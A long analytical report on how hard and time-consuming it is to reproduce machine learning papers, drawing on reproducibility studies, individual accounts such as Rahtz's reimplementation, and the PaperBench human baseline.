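The team sorted the problems it met into 20 types and counted 69 instances. The table lists the 12 types most relevant to a rebuild. The last column shows how many of the papers with each problem the team failed to reproduce, calculated from rounded published rates. The team failed with half of the 22 papers overall, so if a problem were unrelated to failure, about half of the papers with that problem would be counted in that column.

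| Problem | Papers affected | Of these, not reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset found online differs from the one specified | 5 | 5 |
| Division into training, validation and test data not described | 4 | 4 |
| Preprocessed data not shared | 4 | 3 |
| Code shared only in compiled form | 2 | 2 |
| Experiment described ambiguously | 7 | 5 |
| Method described ambiguously | 5 | 3 |
| Implementation described ambiguously | 12 | 7 |
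| Settings or hyperparameters not shared | 6 | 2 |
| Code for the method shared, but not for the experiments | 5 | 1 |
| Random starting values not specified in the code | 4 | 0 |
| Unclear which version of the code produced the results | 3 | 0 |
| Code poorly documented | 1 | 0 |

Problems with data have the clearest link to failure. Researchers train a program on one part of a dataset and test it on another, and the accuracy they measure depends on which examples are in each part. A team that doesn't know the split can implement the method correctly and still get different numbers, and it can't tell whether the split or a bug is the cause. A mismatched dataset has the same effect. The team often had to identify datasets by name alone, and a dataset can change without being renamed.

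Even these patterns rest on very few papers. Five papers picked at random from the 22 would all be failures 1.8% of the time, and four papers 4.5% of the time. With 20 types of problem, one or two such patterns could easily be luck, though these figures would be fairly convincing for a single suspected cause. The team also fitted a logistic regression, a formula that gives each problem a weight and predicts success or failure from the total. It classified 91% of the papers correctly, but these were the same 22 papers the team had used to fit it. With 20 adjustable weights, a formula can match 22 papers well even if most of the weights mean nothing.

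Ambiguous writing was the most common problem, accounting for 24 of the 69 instances, but it was only slightly more common among the failures than among the successes. The team suggests that it matters which details are missing, but did not record them. Missing hyperparameters went with success more often than with failure, contrary to Raff's finding. His comparison deserves more weight because it includes 55 papers that didn't specify hyperparameters, while the team's includes only six.

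Gundersen and colleagues were most surprised that poorly documented code, missing parts and unclear versions were not associated with failure. They write that "Sharing some code is sufficient." Their sample can't support such a general claim. They recorded poor documentation of code for only one paper. Problems with released code can also occur only in papers that released it, and the team reproduced all but one of those. Flawed code therefore looks harmless in the table because having any code is such an advantage over having none.

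A fair test would compare papers with good code to papers with bad code, but only seven papers can be used for this, and the team failed to reproduce just one of them. The team reproduced all three papers with an unclear version. If version problems had no effect, three papers picked at random from the seven would exclude the one failure 57% of the time. The same result would also be quite likely if version problems did some harm.

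The definition of success also hides the effect of missing code. The team stopped work on four of the seven papers because code was missing, leaving 28 of their 61 experiments unfinished. Three of the four still count as reproduced, because unfinished experiments don't affect the label. The gaps would still matter to someone who needed those experiments.

### Thirty minutes, then no limit

*Repeatability in Computer Systems Research* (Collberg and Proebsting, 2016), a University of Arizona study outside machine learning, shows more directly what happens when researchers relax a time limit. It examined 601 papers on subjects such as databases, compilers and computer security. Collberg and Proebsting started the project after trying to test the claims of a security paper in 2012. When its authors didn't send the code, they tried to reimplement the system and failed. They found an undefined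 variable and an unused function in the paper. One author eventually replied that he remembered little of the work, and the authors' university could not confirm that any of its computers still held the code.

In the study, student assistants looked for each paper's code and emailed the authors if they couldn't find it. They then tried to build the code (turn the source files into a program that can run). One assistant had 30 minutes to do this, and if they failed, another tried with no time limit. The researchers left out papers that had no code behind their results or needed special hardware. The rates below are shares of the remaining papers, including those whose code the team never obtained.

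| Condition | What counts as a success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | The team built the code within 30 minutes | 32.3% |
| B | The team built the code, with no time limit | 48.3% |
| C | As B, or the authors said it builds with reasonable effort | 54.0% |

Removing the time limit raised the number of successful builds by half, though some of the increase may have come from having a different person make the second attempt. Condition C also counts systems that the team failed to build but whose authors said they would build. That count might have been higher if more than 59.5% of the authors had answered the survey.

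More than half of the failures under condition A may have had nothing to do with building the code. *Measuring Reproducibility in Computer Systems Research* (Collberg, Proebsting and colleagues, 2013) is an earlier edition of the study with only the 30-minute attempt. The team had code for 231 papers and built it for 123 of them, or 53%. Of those 123 programs, 102 then ran without errors. The overall success rate was reported as 24.9% because papers whose authors refused to send code or didn't reply also counted as failures. The 53% is more relevant to anyone who already has the code, but it covers only the first step of a rerun. The 30 minutes excluded downloading and installing software, and the team never checked whether the programs gave the published results.

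Volunteers later rechecked some of the 2013 failures. They managed to build 34 systems that the students had failed to build and confirmed only two failures, according to Brown University's page *Examining "Reproducibility in Computer Science"*. The volunteers were supposed to make only minimal changes and to reject any system that took ingenuity to build. They probably chose systems they expected to work, so the true share of mistaken failures must be lower than 34 out of 36. But even if all 77 reported failures still awaiting a recheck were genuine, the students had been wrong about 30% of the total. Some of the original failures therefore came from a short time limit or from inexperience, and had little to do with the code.

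The authors' replies to Collberg and Proebsting also show how research groups lose systems. One group had lost an entire implementation when three disks failed together. Another had a complex prototype that only one student knew how to operate, and that student had left. A third had written software for an operating system that no longer existed, and doubted that many people could get it to work on new hardware. Among 177 authors who answered a question about versions, 83.1% said their published code was the version that produced the paper's results, and 4.5% said they could no longer provide that version.

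### "Reasonable effort" without a clock

Some researchers limit effort without counting hours. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) collected 18 papers from four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, all proposing deep learning methods for recommending items such as films. They reported that they could reproduce seven (39%) "with reasonable effort".

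The replication team counted a paper as reproducible only if its authors' code worked with minimal changes and at least one of the original datasets was available, along with its split into training and test data or enough information to reconstruct that split. They asked authors for anything missing and waited 30 days. If the released code was only a skeleton of the method, they classed the paper as not reproducible and did not try to write the rest.

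Nobody spent 40 or 400 hours trying to reimplement the other 11 papers, so they differ from the attempts on which Gundersen's team ran out of time. The 61% failure rate shows how often the materials for a rerun were missing, and another year would not have changed it without more code or data. A group willing to write its own code might reproduce more of the 18, though Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues warn that papers leave out many small details that can change the results.

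They also tested whether the methods were worth reproducing by comparing them with simple older ones. They tuned the older methods carefully, which the original authors had often done only for their own, and these often beat six of the seven reproduced methods. In a larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), simple methods could outperform 11 of 12. People who need a working recommender, and don't care which method it uses, might avoid a difficult reimplementation by tuning an easy one. These results cover one field in one period and are no reason to expect simple substitutes for today's large models.

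### How the cap changes the failure rate

Raising a time cap lets a team reproduce papers that only needed more hours, but not papers that nobody could reproduce. Suppose ten papers come without code. Eight would take 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 70, 100 and 200 hours to reproduce, and the other two are impossible to reproduce. Suppose also that having the original code would cut each of the eight times to a quarter, but the other two would still be impossible.

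| Cap | Reproduced without code | Reproduced with code |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 40 hours | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 80 hours | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| None | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Without code, the failure rate for the same ten papers is 100% under a three-hour limit, which some experiments on AI assistance use, and 20% with no limit. When people have as long as they need, the success rate is the same with or without code, so in this example code only saves time. A study with a 40-hour limit would still find that code raises the success rate from 40% to 70%.

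A study's results also depend on how it scores unfinished work. Under Gundersen and colleagues' rules, a longer cap could turn a Failure into a Partial Success, because one matching experiment is enough, or a Success into a Partial Success, because any additional experiment might not match. The team ran out of time on two of its six Successes, leaving 16 of those two papers' 22 experiments unfinished. With 80 hours per paper, it might have reproduced more papers at least partly but reported fewer full Successes.

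A team with months available would probably exceed the 33% success rate for papers without code, as long as it is as capable as Gundersen's team and the original data still exist. The difference depends on how many of the seven attempts that ran out of time would eventually have succeeded, and nobody went back to check.

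## What challenge entrants, students and individual researchers report about their effort

Some people who reproduce papers for a public challenge, for a university course or in their spare time work well past the 40-hour limit that Gundersen's team set, and a few spend months on a single paper. Their accounts describe what happens after that limit, although few of them recorded their hours.

### The ML Reproducibility Challenge

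In the ML Reproducibility Challenge, entrants choose a conference paper, try to reproduce its results and write a report. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, trace it to 2018, when entrants tested papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The organisers chose ICLR partly because its timetable suited university courses. Most entrants were students who took part as their final project for a graduate machine learning course. ICLR also publishes submissions during review, on a website where entrants could question the authors. The organisers ran the challenge on ICLR papers again in 2019, and then on NeurIPS 2019 papers.

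For the NeurIPS edition, entrants claimed 173 of the 1,427 accepted papers, or 12%, and reviewers received 84 reports. Claiming a paper only meant signing up to try it, although Hicsonmez and colleagues describe the 173 as papers "submitted" to the challenge. If each report covered one paper, at least 89 of the claimed papers never led to a report that reached reviewers. The totals don't separate entrants who got stuck from those who switched to another project before starting. An entrant who got stuck after 60 hours would count as a censored attempt, while a switch before starting gives no information about difficulty.

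By 2020 and 2021, the reports followed a template. Akella, Koop and Alhoori (2023), in *Laying foundations to quantify the "Effort of Reproducibility"*, describe three sections in which entrants had to list the claims they tested, explain what was easy and explain what was difficult. Entrants did not have to report the number of hours they worked in any of these sections. Successful entrants could publish their reports in ReScience, a peer-reviewed journal for reproductions.

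A failure rate calculated from these reports would be misleading, because entrants choose their own papers. A student with one term and one graphics card has good reason to choose a paper with released code and short training runs. Someone whose attempt fails may never finish the report. Reviewers may also be harder on a report of failure, because the fault could lie with the student. Pineau and colleagues point out that the field demands much more evidence to overturn a published finding than to publish a new one.

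Suppose entrants make 100 attempts and 40 of them fail. If 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures end in a published report, readers will see 48 successes and four failures, a failure rate of 8% instead of 40%. Selection could also work the other way, since some entrants might pick a paper because they doubt its claims. But all 70 reproductions in the reports that Akella and colleagues analysed succeeded.

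Belz and colleagues (2021), by contrast, found that at most 14% of experiments led to accurately reproduced results in their review of reproductions in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. They counted experiments and required accurate numbers, while a challenge report can succeed by confirming a few claims. Neither 100% nor 14% is a sensible estimate of the chance that a capable team could rebuild a given method.

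The challenge also provides little evidence about the largest systems, since few students have the machines to train them. Pineau and colleagues mention AlphaGo and the language model BERT as examples that most researchers couldn't afford to attempt, but note that others reproduced both within months of their release, if not weeks. That is encouraging for well-equipped teams, but it is only calendar time, not the number of people involved or the hours they worked.

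### Reasons for effort without a measure of it

Akella and colleagues wanted to find out why some papers take more effort to reproduce than others. They collected 87 articles from the 2020 and 2021 challenges and removed two editorials and 15 articles that were not about machine learning, which left 70 reports. They read these repeatedly and sorted the entrants' explanations into categories.

Entrants most often said that available code and supporting materials had made the work easier. The most common difficulties were missing steps or architecture details, followed by smaller omissions that the researchers call "nuance details". Many entrants also reported lacking computing power or hyperparameters, which limited how much of a paper they could check.

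Despite its title, the study doesn't quantify effort. It gives no hours or score for any paper and makes no predictions about new ones. The number of entrants who complained of a missing detail doesn't show whether working it out took an afternoon or a month. The study also covers only 70 successful attempts, so it's unclear whether missing steps were just as common, or far more common, in attempts that people abandoned.

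The researchers also ran a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that often occur in the same documents. One group from the "What was easy" sections consisted of "correspondence", "addressed", "peer-review" and "copyright". They conclude from this that contact with the original authors can make reproduction easier. But the words look more like a journal's standard notice telling readers where to send correspondence, which the software could have extracted along with the text. Raff's emails are better evidence on whether contact helps, despite their problems.

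### Ninety-three students and three papers

University courses could provide much better data, because a teacher can give many students the same paper and ask them to record their time. Storks, Yu and colleagues did this in *NLP Reproducibility For All* (2023) with 93 students, mostly at graduate level, in an introductory language processing course at the University of Michigan.

They first looked for suitable papers by trying to rerun one experiment from each of 24 papers from 2018 to 2022, all with public code and data. They allowed themselves two hours to set up the code and four hours of machine time on a single graphics processor (GPU). Four of the 24 papers (17%) worked within those limits. Training took too long for some of the others, and some had code that didn't run on the university's computers, incomplete instructions or results that differed from the published ones.

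This success rate is much lower than the six out of seven that Gundersen's team achieved with code and data, but the limits were much tighter. A paper that needed a five-hour training run would have failed here even if its code was perfect. The 83% failure rate therefore mostly shows how little can be done in two hours, even with the original code.

Storks and colleagues dropped one of the four papers because it was too quick and assigned each student one of the remaining three.

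| Paper | Students | Team's setup time | Team's machine time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 2 hours | 0.5 hours |
| B | 30 | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| C | 29 | 2 hours | 2 hours |

The students reported their own setup time, which covers installing software, preparing data and getting the programs to run. It excludes waiting for the programs to finish, so it is close to active hours. It also excludes reading the paper and writing up the results, which the students had to log separately. The machine time comes from the computing cluster's records.

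The students' setup times ranged from under an hour to nearly 30 hours, even though the team already knew that the papers worked and everyone had the authors' code and the same computers. The median for each of the three papers was above the team's two hours. Some students also used several times as much machine time as the team, probably because they kept rerunning code while they looked for mistakes. On average, the students' results came within 3% of the published ones.

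Skill accounted for only part of this spread. Students with more programming experience tended to finish sooner, but setup time correlated most strongly (−0.43) with how well students had understood an earlier homework exercise on LSTMs, a type of neural network for sequences. Storks and colleagues square this correlation to conclude that skill explains at most 18.5% of the variation. They used a rank correlation, so this figure applies to the order in which the students finished, not the number of hours between them. The students had rated their own skill, and all were beginners. Skill would probably have a stronger effect in a comparison that included professional researchers.

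Students who understood the paper better, as measured by multiple-choice questions about its aims, method and results, were not detectably faster. This does not necessarily contradict Raff's finding on readability, because he was writing new code from the paper's text, while the students had working code and mostly struggled with installation. The most common complaint, from 38 responses, was that the authors had not properly specified which software libraries and versions the code needed.

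Storks and colleagues argue that the help a paper's authors provide matters more than the reader's skill. They asked students which items on a standard reproducibility checklist had been helpful, such as a list of the best hyperparameters, and tested whether the answers correlated with setup time. The answers accounted for 62% of the variation in setup time for paper C, 53% for paper A and 15% for paper B. But every student assigned to paper C had the same code and instructions, so differences between their answers can't reflect differences in what its authors had done. They more likely show where each student ran into trouble. For paper A, students who marked the hyperparameter item as helpful took longer than those who didn't. To measure the effect of authors' efforts, the team would have needed many more than three papers.

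### Hours for a complete reimplementation

Nobody seems to have timed a whole class of students writing new code from papers, so estimates come from individuals and employers. When DeepMind, an AI company, advertised for research engineers on two safety teams in 2022, it offered a rough rule that anyone who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in "a few hundred hours" was probably worth interviewing. The figure isn't a measurement, but DeepMind is unlikely to have used it if good candidates routinely finished within a week. A few hundred hours is several times the limit that Gundersen's team set.

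In *Reinforcement Learning with OpenAI's Spinning Up*, a programmer with a full-time job describes working about 15 hours a week for six months, or roughly 390 hours, to learn deep reinforcement learning by reimplementing its methods. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. The same account mentions Daniel Ziegler, who spent six full-time weeks reading and implementing key papers before the AI company OpenAI hired him, which would be 240 hours at 40 hours a week. Both totals include learning a new field and cover more than one method, so they can't be converted into hours per paper.

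### Rahtz's eight months

Matthew Rahtz gives a more detailed account of reproducing a single paper in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). He reimplemented a 2017 method by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, in which a person watches pairs of short video clips of a program's behaviour and chooses the better one. A neural network called the reward predictor learns from these choices which behaviour people prefer. The program then learns to behave in ways that the predictor scores highly.

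Rahtz planned to finish in three months of spare-time work, which he meant as a pessimistic estimate, but it took about eight. He attributes much of the delay to other things in his life, so the eight months are a poor guide to how much work it took. He advises doubling the estimate for a side project, which would have given him six months, still about two too few.

He also tracked his hours, for the first time on a side project, and was surprised by how he had spent them. Debugging the program until it worked in a supposedly simple test environment took four times as long as writing the first version.

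He used much more computing time than a simple rerun would require: 442 hours of GPU time, 7,700 hours of processor-core time on Google's cloud service and 1,500 hours on his university's cluster, where each job ran on between four and 16 cores. The cloud services cost him about $850, and the university's machines were free. An organisation could easily afford that, but the time is harder to avoid. A program that could reliably win the video game Pong took up to ten hours to train, so he often had to wait until the next morning to see whether a change had worked.

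At first he dealt with this by trying one idea after another, as he would have in ordinary programming, where a test takes seconds. A week could pass without progress. He became more productive when he ran fewer experiments and spent longer working out what might be wrong, sometimes going several days without starting a run. He also wrote down nearly everything he tried, because some bugs only made sense when he compared results from weeks apart.

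This is one person's experience with a kind of method that is particularly hard to reproduce. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (Semmelrock, Kopeinik and colleagues, 2023) describes reinforcement learning as especially prone to reproducibility problems because it adds more sources of randomness to training. The paper Rahtz reproduced also combined two learning systems that depended on each other, and he recommends choosing papers with fewer components. He would also no longer write the reinforcement learning component himself, because it is hard to tell whether that component is the cause when the whole system fails. A team rebuilding a lost system wouldn't always have these choices.

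### Silent errors

A training program with a mistake in it may run to the end and even learn something, only less than it should. Many other programming mistakes crash the program or give an obviously wrong answer, but here the person debugging has no error message to start from and can't be sure there is an error at all.

Rahtz's longest delay came from a mistake of this kind. The first version of his program failed to learn, and he took a couple of months to find out why. Researchers usually normalise a neural network's inputs, meaning they rescale them to a standard range. Rahtz's program used images of the game in two places, and he had forgotten to normalise them in the second, where they trained the reward predictor. The rewards had a similar problem. The predictor's accuracy looked fine, so he had no reason to suspect it.

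He found the cause almost by accident. The network worked much better when he gave it the difference between successive images instead of the images themselves, but he didn't understand why the improvement was so large. Subtracting one image from the next turned the unchanging background into zeros, which suggested that the scale of the numbers had been wrong.

Another mistake involved dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. The predictor should have processed both clips in a pair with the same parts switched off, but Rahtz's code chose the parts separately for each clip. When he corrected this, training stopped working, although the predictor's accuracy stayed the same. He doesn't explain why, but he may have chosen other settings that suited the faulty version. A correct change can therefore make results worse, and someone rebuilding a system would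 reject it if they kept only changes that improved results.

For several months, he also missed an error in how his program divided work between parallel processes. The only sign was a small, steady fall in the number of images processed per second, which he ignored.

In *challenges of spinning up* (2023), another programmer describes a similar problem with DDPG, a reinforcement learning method. DDPG trains one network to estimate future rewards and a second to choose actions with high estimates. A coding mistake made the estimates poor, so the problem showed up in a different part of the system, as bad actions. After the programmer fixed the mistake, the results closely matched OpenAI's published benchmarks.

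OpenAI's *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher* advises people to start with very simple tasks, ideally ones where an experiment takes less than five minutes. Short experiments let people check each guess quickly, but debugging can still take a long time, as Rahtz found in his own simple environment. He warns that people who design such a task themselves can easily get its rewards wrong, which adds another possible cause of failure to investigate.

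### Details that are only in the code

Some delays come from information missing from the paper. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017) reimplemented a well-known program that learned to play Atari video games. In *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, they explain that original publications can't always describe every important setting and engineering solution in such a complex system. Hicsonmez and colleagues see the same problem in recent papers.

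Semmelrock and colleagues cite a review of language processing research in which small changes to details that can look too minor to report, such as how rare a word must be before a program ignores it, could drastically alter performance. Whenever a reproduction's results differed from the published ones in that review, they were worse. This may be because authors tune these details over many experiments, while the people reproducing the work have to guess any that the paper leaves out. Authors may also publish the best of several runs, which would produce the same pattern even if the second team made no mistakes.

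Newer work on language models has the same difficulty. Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the idea behind the method that Rahtz reproduced. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* describes an attempt to reproduce an early OpenAI project of this kind and gives a long checklist of the details that mattered. The checklist was inspired by an earlier article that covers only PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in the project, and lists 37 such details.

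The Hugging Face team had OpenAI's code for comparison and aimed to match both OpenAI's final results and its learning curves, which show how performance changes during training. Matching the curves is harder than matching a final score, but it makes debugging easier because curves that separate early point to a problem near the start of training. A team that has lost the original code could still compare curves if it has the original training logs.

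Access to someone else's implementation can also save a lot of time. The programmer who had trouble with DDPG found it useful to turn ambiguous mathematics into code, but concluded that it would have been better to consult existing implementations sooner instead of staying stuck for long periods. Rahtz likewise recommends checking how one expert's code calculates a running variance, because that step of normalisation is easy to get wrong. People working only from papers could not look up a difficult step in this way, so they would probably need more hours.

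### Variation between random seeds

With some methods, the random starting value of a training run, called its seed, decides whether the program learns anything.

Near the end of his project, Rahtz returned to one of his simplest tasks, moving a dot to the centre of a square. He had already solved it, but now the program failed to learn. He ran the job that had originally worked three more times, and only one run succeeded. He had been lucky the first time, which had led him to think his hyperparameters were good.

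If the true success rate is one in three, a correct program fails two times out of three, so a single failed run is little evidence that the program is wrong. Three failures in a row would still occur with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%. Rahtz would have needed eight runs to bring the chance of wrongly rejecting a correct program below 5%, because (2/3)⁷ is 5.9% and (2/3)⁸ is 3.9%. These figures only indicate how large the problem can be, since three runs are too few to establish the one-in-three rate.

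Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) argue in *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* that randomness in standard test environments, combined with variability in the methods themselves, makes published results hard to interpret. Without significance tests, it is difficult to say whether a new method is better than an old one. A team can therefore waste weeks trying to match a number that the original researchers would not get again.

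Repeating every run greatly increases the computing time an experiment needs. Google Research's *Reducing the Computational Cost of Deep Reinforcement Learning Research* gives the example of testing Rainbow, a method for playing Atari games, on the usual set of 57 games. Training takes about five days per game, and researchers commonly repeat it at least five times. Five runs per game take 34,200 GPU hours in total (57 × 5 × 5 days), which is five days on 285 GPUs or almost four years on one.

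Fixing the seed removes some of this variation, but it doesn't always help when people rewrite the code. Semmelrock and colleagues cite experiments in which the same algorithm with the same seeds gave different results in PyTorch and in TensorFlow, another deep learning library. Different processors and compiler settings can also change the outcome. However, Semmelrock and colleagues also describe a study of networks that divide images into regions, in which the differences between runs were slight and not statistically significant, and the conclusions stayed the same.

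### One debugging loop in sequence and in parallel

Long runs, uncertain causes and random seeds together multiply the time it takes to debug a reimplementation. Suppose a reimplementation fails to learn and the researcher lists ten equally likely causes, exactly one of which is correct. To test a cause, she changes the code and trains the program for 12 hours with each of three seeds. She stops when a change works.

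One test takes 36 hours of machine time. If the last cause on the list is the right one, she needs ten tests, or 360 hours. On average she needs 5.5 tests, or 198 hours.

| Machines | How she uses them | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One run at a time | 198 hours (8.25 days) | 360 hours (15 days) |
| 3 | All three seeds together, one cause at a time | 66 hours (2.75 days) | 120 hours (5 days) |
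| 30 | All causes and seeds together | 12 hours | 12 hours |

Using 30 machines cuts the average wait from more than eight days to half a day. But it always uses 360 hours of machine time, compared with an average of 198 for the other two arrangements, because it also tests causes she would never have reached.

Her own work is a small part of the total. If she spends half an hour preparing each test and checking the result, ten tests take five hours of her time, however many machines she has. The waits in the table assume that she starts each test as soon as the previous one ends. If she can look at the results only once each evening, every test takes a day even with three machines, and the longest wait is ten days instead of five.

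Thinking before testing can therefore save time. If an hour of thought lets her correctly rule out five of the ten causes, the average number of tests falls from 5.5 to three, which saves her 90 hours of waiting on one machine. For the same reason, it makes sense that Rahtz decided to spend more time on hypotheses and less on experiments, although the advantage shrinks when runs take only a few minutes.

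Three seeds may also be too few. If the corrected program learns only one time in three, as in Rahtz's test, the right change has a 30% chance of failing on all three seeds, which would lead her to rule it out. Eight seeds would reduce this risk to about 4%, but testing all ten causes could then take 960 hours, or 40 days on one machine.

The search takes longer if two mistakes each prevent the program from learning. Correcting only one has no visible effect, so all ten tests fail. Testing all 45 possible pairs with three seeds each would take up to 1,620 hours, or 67.5 days on one machine. She could instead make all ten changes at once and test them in 36 hours, but this fails if any of them does harm, as Rahtz's correction to dropout did.

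All these calculations assume that the true cause is on her list. Rahtz spent a couple of months on his normalisation problem mainly because it hadn't occurred to him to examine the predicted rewards closely. More machines would have let him reject his other theories sooner, but he would still have had to think of the right one.

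## Paid experts rebuilding papers from scratch in PaperBench

Rahtz worked alone on one paper and had to judge his own progress. For PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, Starace and colleagues hired researchers to rebuild recent papers from scratch and graded their work after known numbers of hours. They built the benchmark to test AI systems and recruited people only for comparison, but the human attempts are closely relevant to reconstitution because the participants couldn't use the original code.

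### What a participant has to build

The benchmark consists of 20 papers that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) selected for special presentation in 2024. They cover 12 topics, including reinforcement learning, language models and probabilistic methods. People and AI systems attempting a paper receive its text and an addendum in which the original authors clear up ambiguities. They may search the internet but may not look at the authors' code or anyone else's reproduction.

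The experts handed in a folder of code with a script that ran all the experiments. Starace and colleagues copied each folder to a fresh machine with a single Nvidia A10 GPU, ran the script and graded the output. Results that an expert had obtained earlier on their own machine counted only if the script produced them again. The same rule is sensible when rebuilding a lost training program, since one that works on only one person's computer would be easy to lose again.

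The papers were easier to reproduce than a random sample would have been. Starace and colleagues left out any that required several machines to train, relied on closed models such as GPT-4, needed new data from human subjects or gave too little detail to work from. They then asked the researchers behind 42 papers to help, and 20 agreed. PaperBench therefore includes no papers like the ten that needed a cluster and that Raff failed to reproduce.

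For each paper, two engineers drafted a rubric listing everything a complete reproduction should contain, and one of the paper's authors checked it. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 items in total, from 69 to 1,963 per paper. A submission either passes or fails each item.

| Type of item | What the grader checks | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| Code development | The code contains a correct version of some component | 3,674 |
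| Execution | The script carried out a particular step | 4,076 |
| Result match | The output agrees with a particular finding | 566 |

The instructions allow results to differ from the paper's by a reasonable margin of error as long as the general trends are the same. For example, one item passes if removing a certain term from a forecasting method lowers the method's average score in every setup tested.

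### From passes and fails to a percentage

Each rubric is a tree with the whole paper at the root. The paper's main contributions branch off from the root, and these branches divide until they reach single items. Every branch and item has a weight relative to its siblings, and a branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly beneath it.

Suppose a paper introduces a training method and compares it with an older one. The rubric has one branch for the method and one for the comparison, and its writer considers the method three times as important.

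| Branch (weight) | Item | Type | Weight | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method (3) | Method coded correctly | Code | 2 | Yes |
| | Training run completed | Execution | 1 | Yes |
| | Accuracy agrees with the paper | Result | 1 | No |
| Comparison (1) | Older method coded correctly | Code | 1 | Yes |
| | Comparison run completed | Execution | 1 | No |
| | New method wins by a similar margin | Result | 2 | No |

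The first branch scores (2 + 1) / 4, or 75%, and the second scores 1/4, or 25%. The team has written all of the code correctly but hasn't reproduced any results, and its replication score is (3 × 75% + 1 × 25%) / 4 = 62.5%.

The number of items in a branch doesn't affect its weight. In one real rubric, 1,815 of the 1,963 items are about execution because the paper involves many runs, but the weights above those items limit their combined share of the score. For the same reason, the fact that result items are 7% of the total doesn't mean that results make up only 7% of the score.

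### Eight people and twelve attempts

Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one, at universities including Berkeley, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon. They screened applicants by CV and a technical test. They then chose four of PaperBench's 20 papers, arranged three independent attempts at each, and matched people to the papers they felt most confident about. Some people tried more than one paper, since there were twelve attempts among eight people.

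The participants worked part-time and had up to four weeks. After the first week, the researchers graded all three attempts at each paper and let only the best one continue. Eight of the 12 attempts therefore ended after a week. The participants recorded their hours on a timesheet, including time when their machine ran experiments unattended, for example overnight.

One of the four remaining attempts ended at 24 hours, so the main result covers only three papers. On those, the best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours. OpenAI's o1, the AI system the researchers compared them with, scored 26.6% on the same papers.

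The 41.4% figure is the average partial score of three selected attempts, but later writers often shorten this result in ways that change its meaning. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle to match human researchers in paper replication test* describes it as a success rate by eight researchers. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the 41% next to the best AI agent's 21% in the original study, although the 21% is an average over all 20 papers.

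### Code written, code run and results matched

The participants earned 72.4% of the available credit for writing code, 20.4% for running it and 8.9% for matching the paper's results.

Most of the 41.4% therefore came from code. If each type's weight was about the same in every paper, an overall score of 41.4% means that code items made up between 40% and 51% of the total weight and contributed roughly 29 to 37 of the 41.4 points. These figures are approximate because the weights vary from paper to paper.

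For a rebuild, the 8.9% matters most, because an organisation that has lost a training method wants a model that performs as the old one did, and only the result items test for that. Rahtz's first program, with its unnormalised images, could have earned credit for nearly all of its code and for running to the end, yet it learned nothing useful. Starace and colleagues grade execution and results separately because, they say, nobody can fully establish whether code is correct without running it.

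The 72.4% may also be less accurate than the other two figures. The researchers normally had an AI model, o3-mini, grade each item, and in their tests it agreed with human graders much better on results than on code. Its F1 score, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.5, was 0.94 for result items and 0.72 for code items.

The participants matched only 8.9% of results, probably mostly because the script never carried out the experiments, rather than because the experiments ran and disagreed with the paper. A result can't match if its experiment never ran, and the participants earned only a fifth of the credit for running things. Their score fell 52 points from writing to running, and another 11.5 points from running to matching. The 8.9% therefore isn't the probability that a capable person can reproduce a result. More hours might have helped with many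 of the experiments that didn't run. Some steps may also have failed because of bugs that would have taken a long time to fix, as in Rahtz's case, and the percentages don't separate these from steps that nobody had reached.

The rule about the script could also have lowered both figures. A participant who ran an experiment by hand and saw the right result, but didn't add the experiment to the script, would have got no credit for running it or for the result.

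### How the score grew

Starace and colleagues graded copies of each person's work from several points in time and did the same for a 36-hour run by o1. The AI system wrote a lot of code in the first hour, but its score hardly rose after that. People's scores rose slowly in the early hours, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and passed o1's only after 24 hours.

A study that stopped after six hours would have shown a 2024 AI system outperforming PhD researchers at this work. It would also have badly underestimated the researchers, since much of what a person does in the first hours earns no points until later. Any short time cap on reimplementation has the same problem. Even within Gundersen's 40 hours, the team may have spent a long time at the start of each paper learning the method, with nothing to run.

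The participants also couldn't see the rubric, so they had to infer from the paper what was important. They couldn't check their score to see whether a change had helped, as people can in benchmark tasks that come with a scoring program. People rebuilding a lost system would be in a similar position until their first full training run.

### Help that the participants had

Several features of the baseline probably made the scores higher than unaided people would have achieved from the paper alone.

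Participants could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. Starace and colleagues placed no restrictions on how people worked, apart from the websites they had to avoid. The 41.4% is therefore a score for people with AI assistance available, and they may have relied on it most for writing code, where they did best. Measuring how much this help affected the score would require a second group who worked on the same papers without AI.

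Raff rarely succeeded when authors didn't answer his emails. The addendum substitutes for such answers by giving PaperBench's participants the authors' clarifications from the start. The authors also helped decide which parts of the paper were out of scope, so participants didn't waste time on those.

The 41.4% score also comes from the best of three attempts at each paper. If individual attempts were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of three would be about 8.5 points above the average, and a typical attempt would have scored about 33%. The real spread could be smaller or larger. PaperBench picked the best attempt after one week, so someone who started slowly might have overtaken the leader by the end. The true best of three would then be even higher, but a typical attempt would still have scored below 41.4%.

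An organisation can reasonably use the best-of-three figure if it plans to start three independent attempts and drop two, but its labour costs would have to include the dropped attempts. If it has only one person for each lost method, an average would be a better guide, as would results from people assigned by availability rather than confidence.

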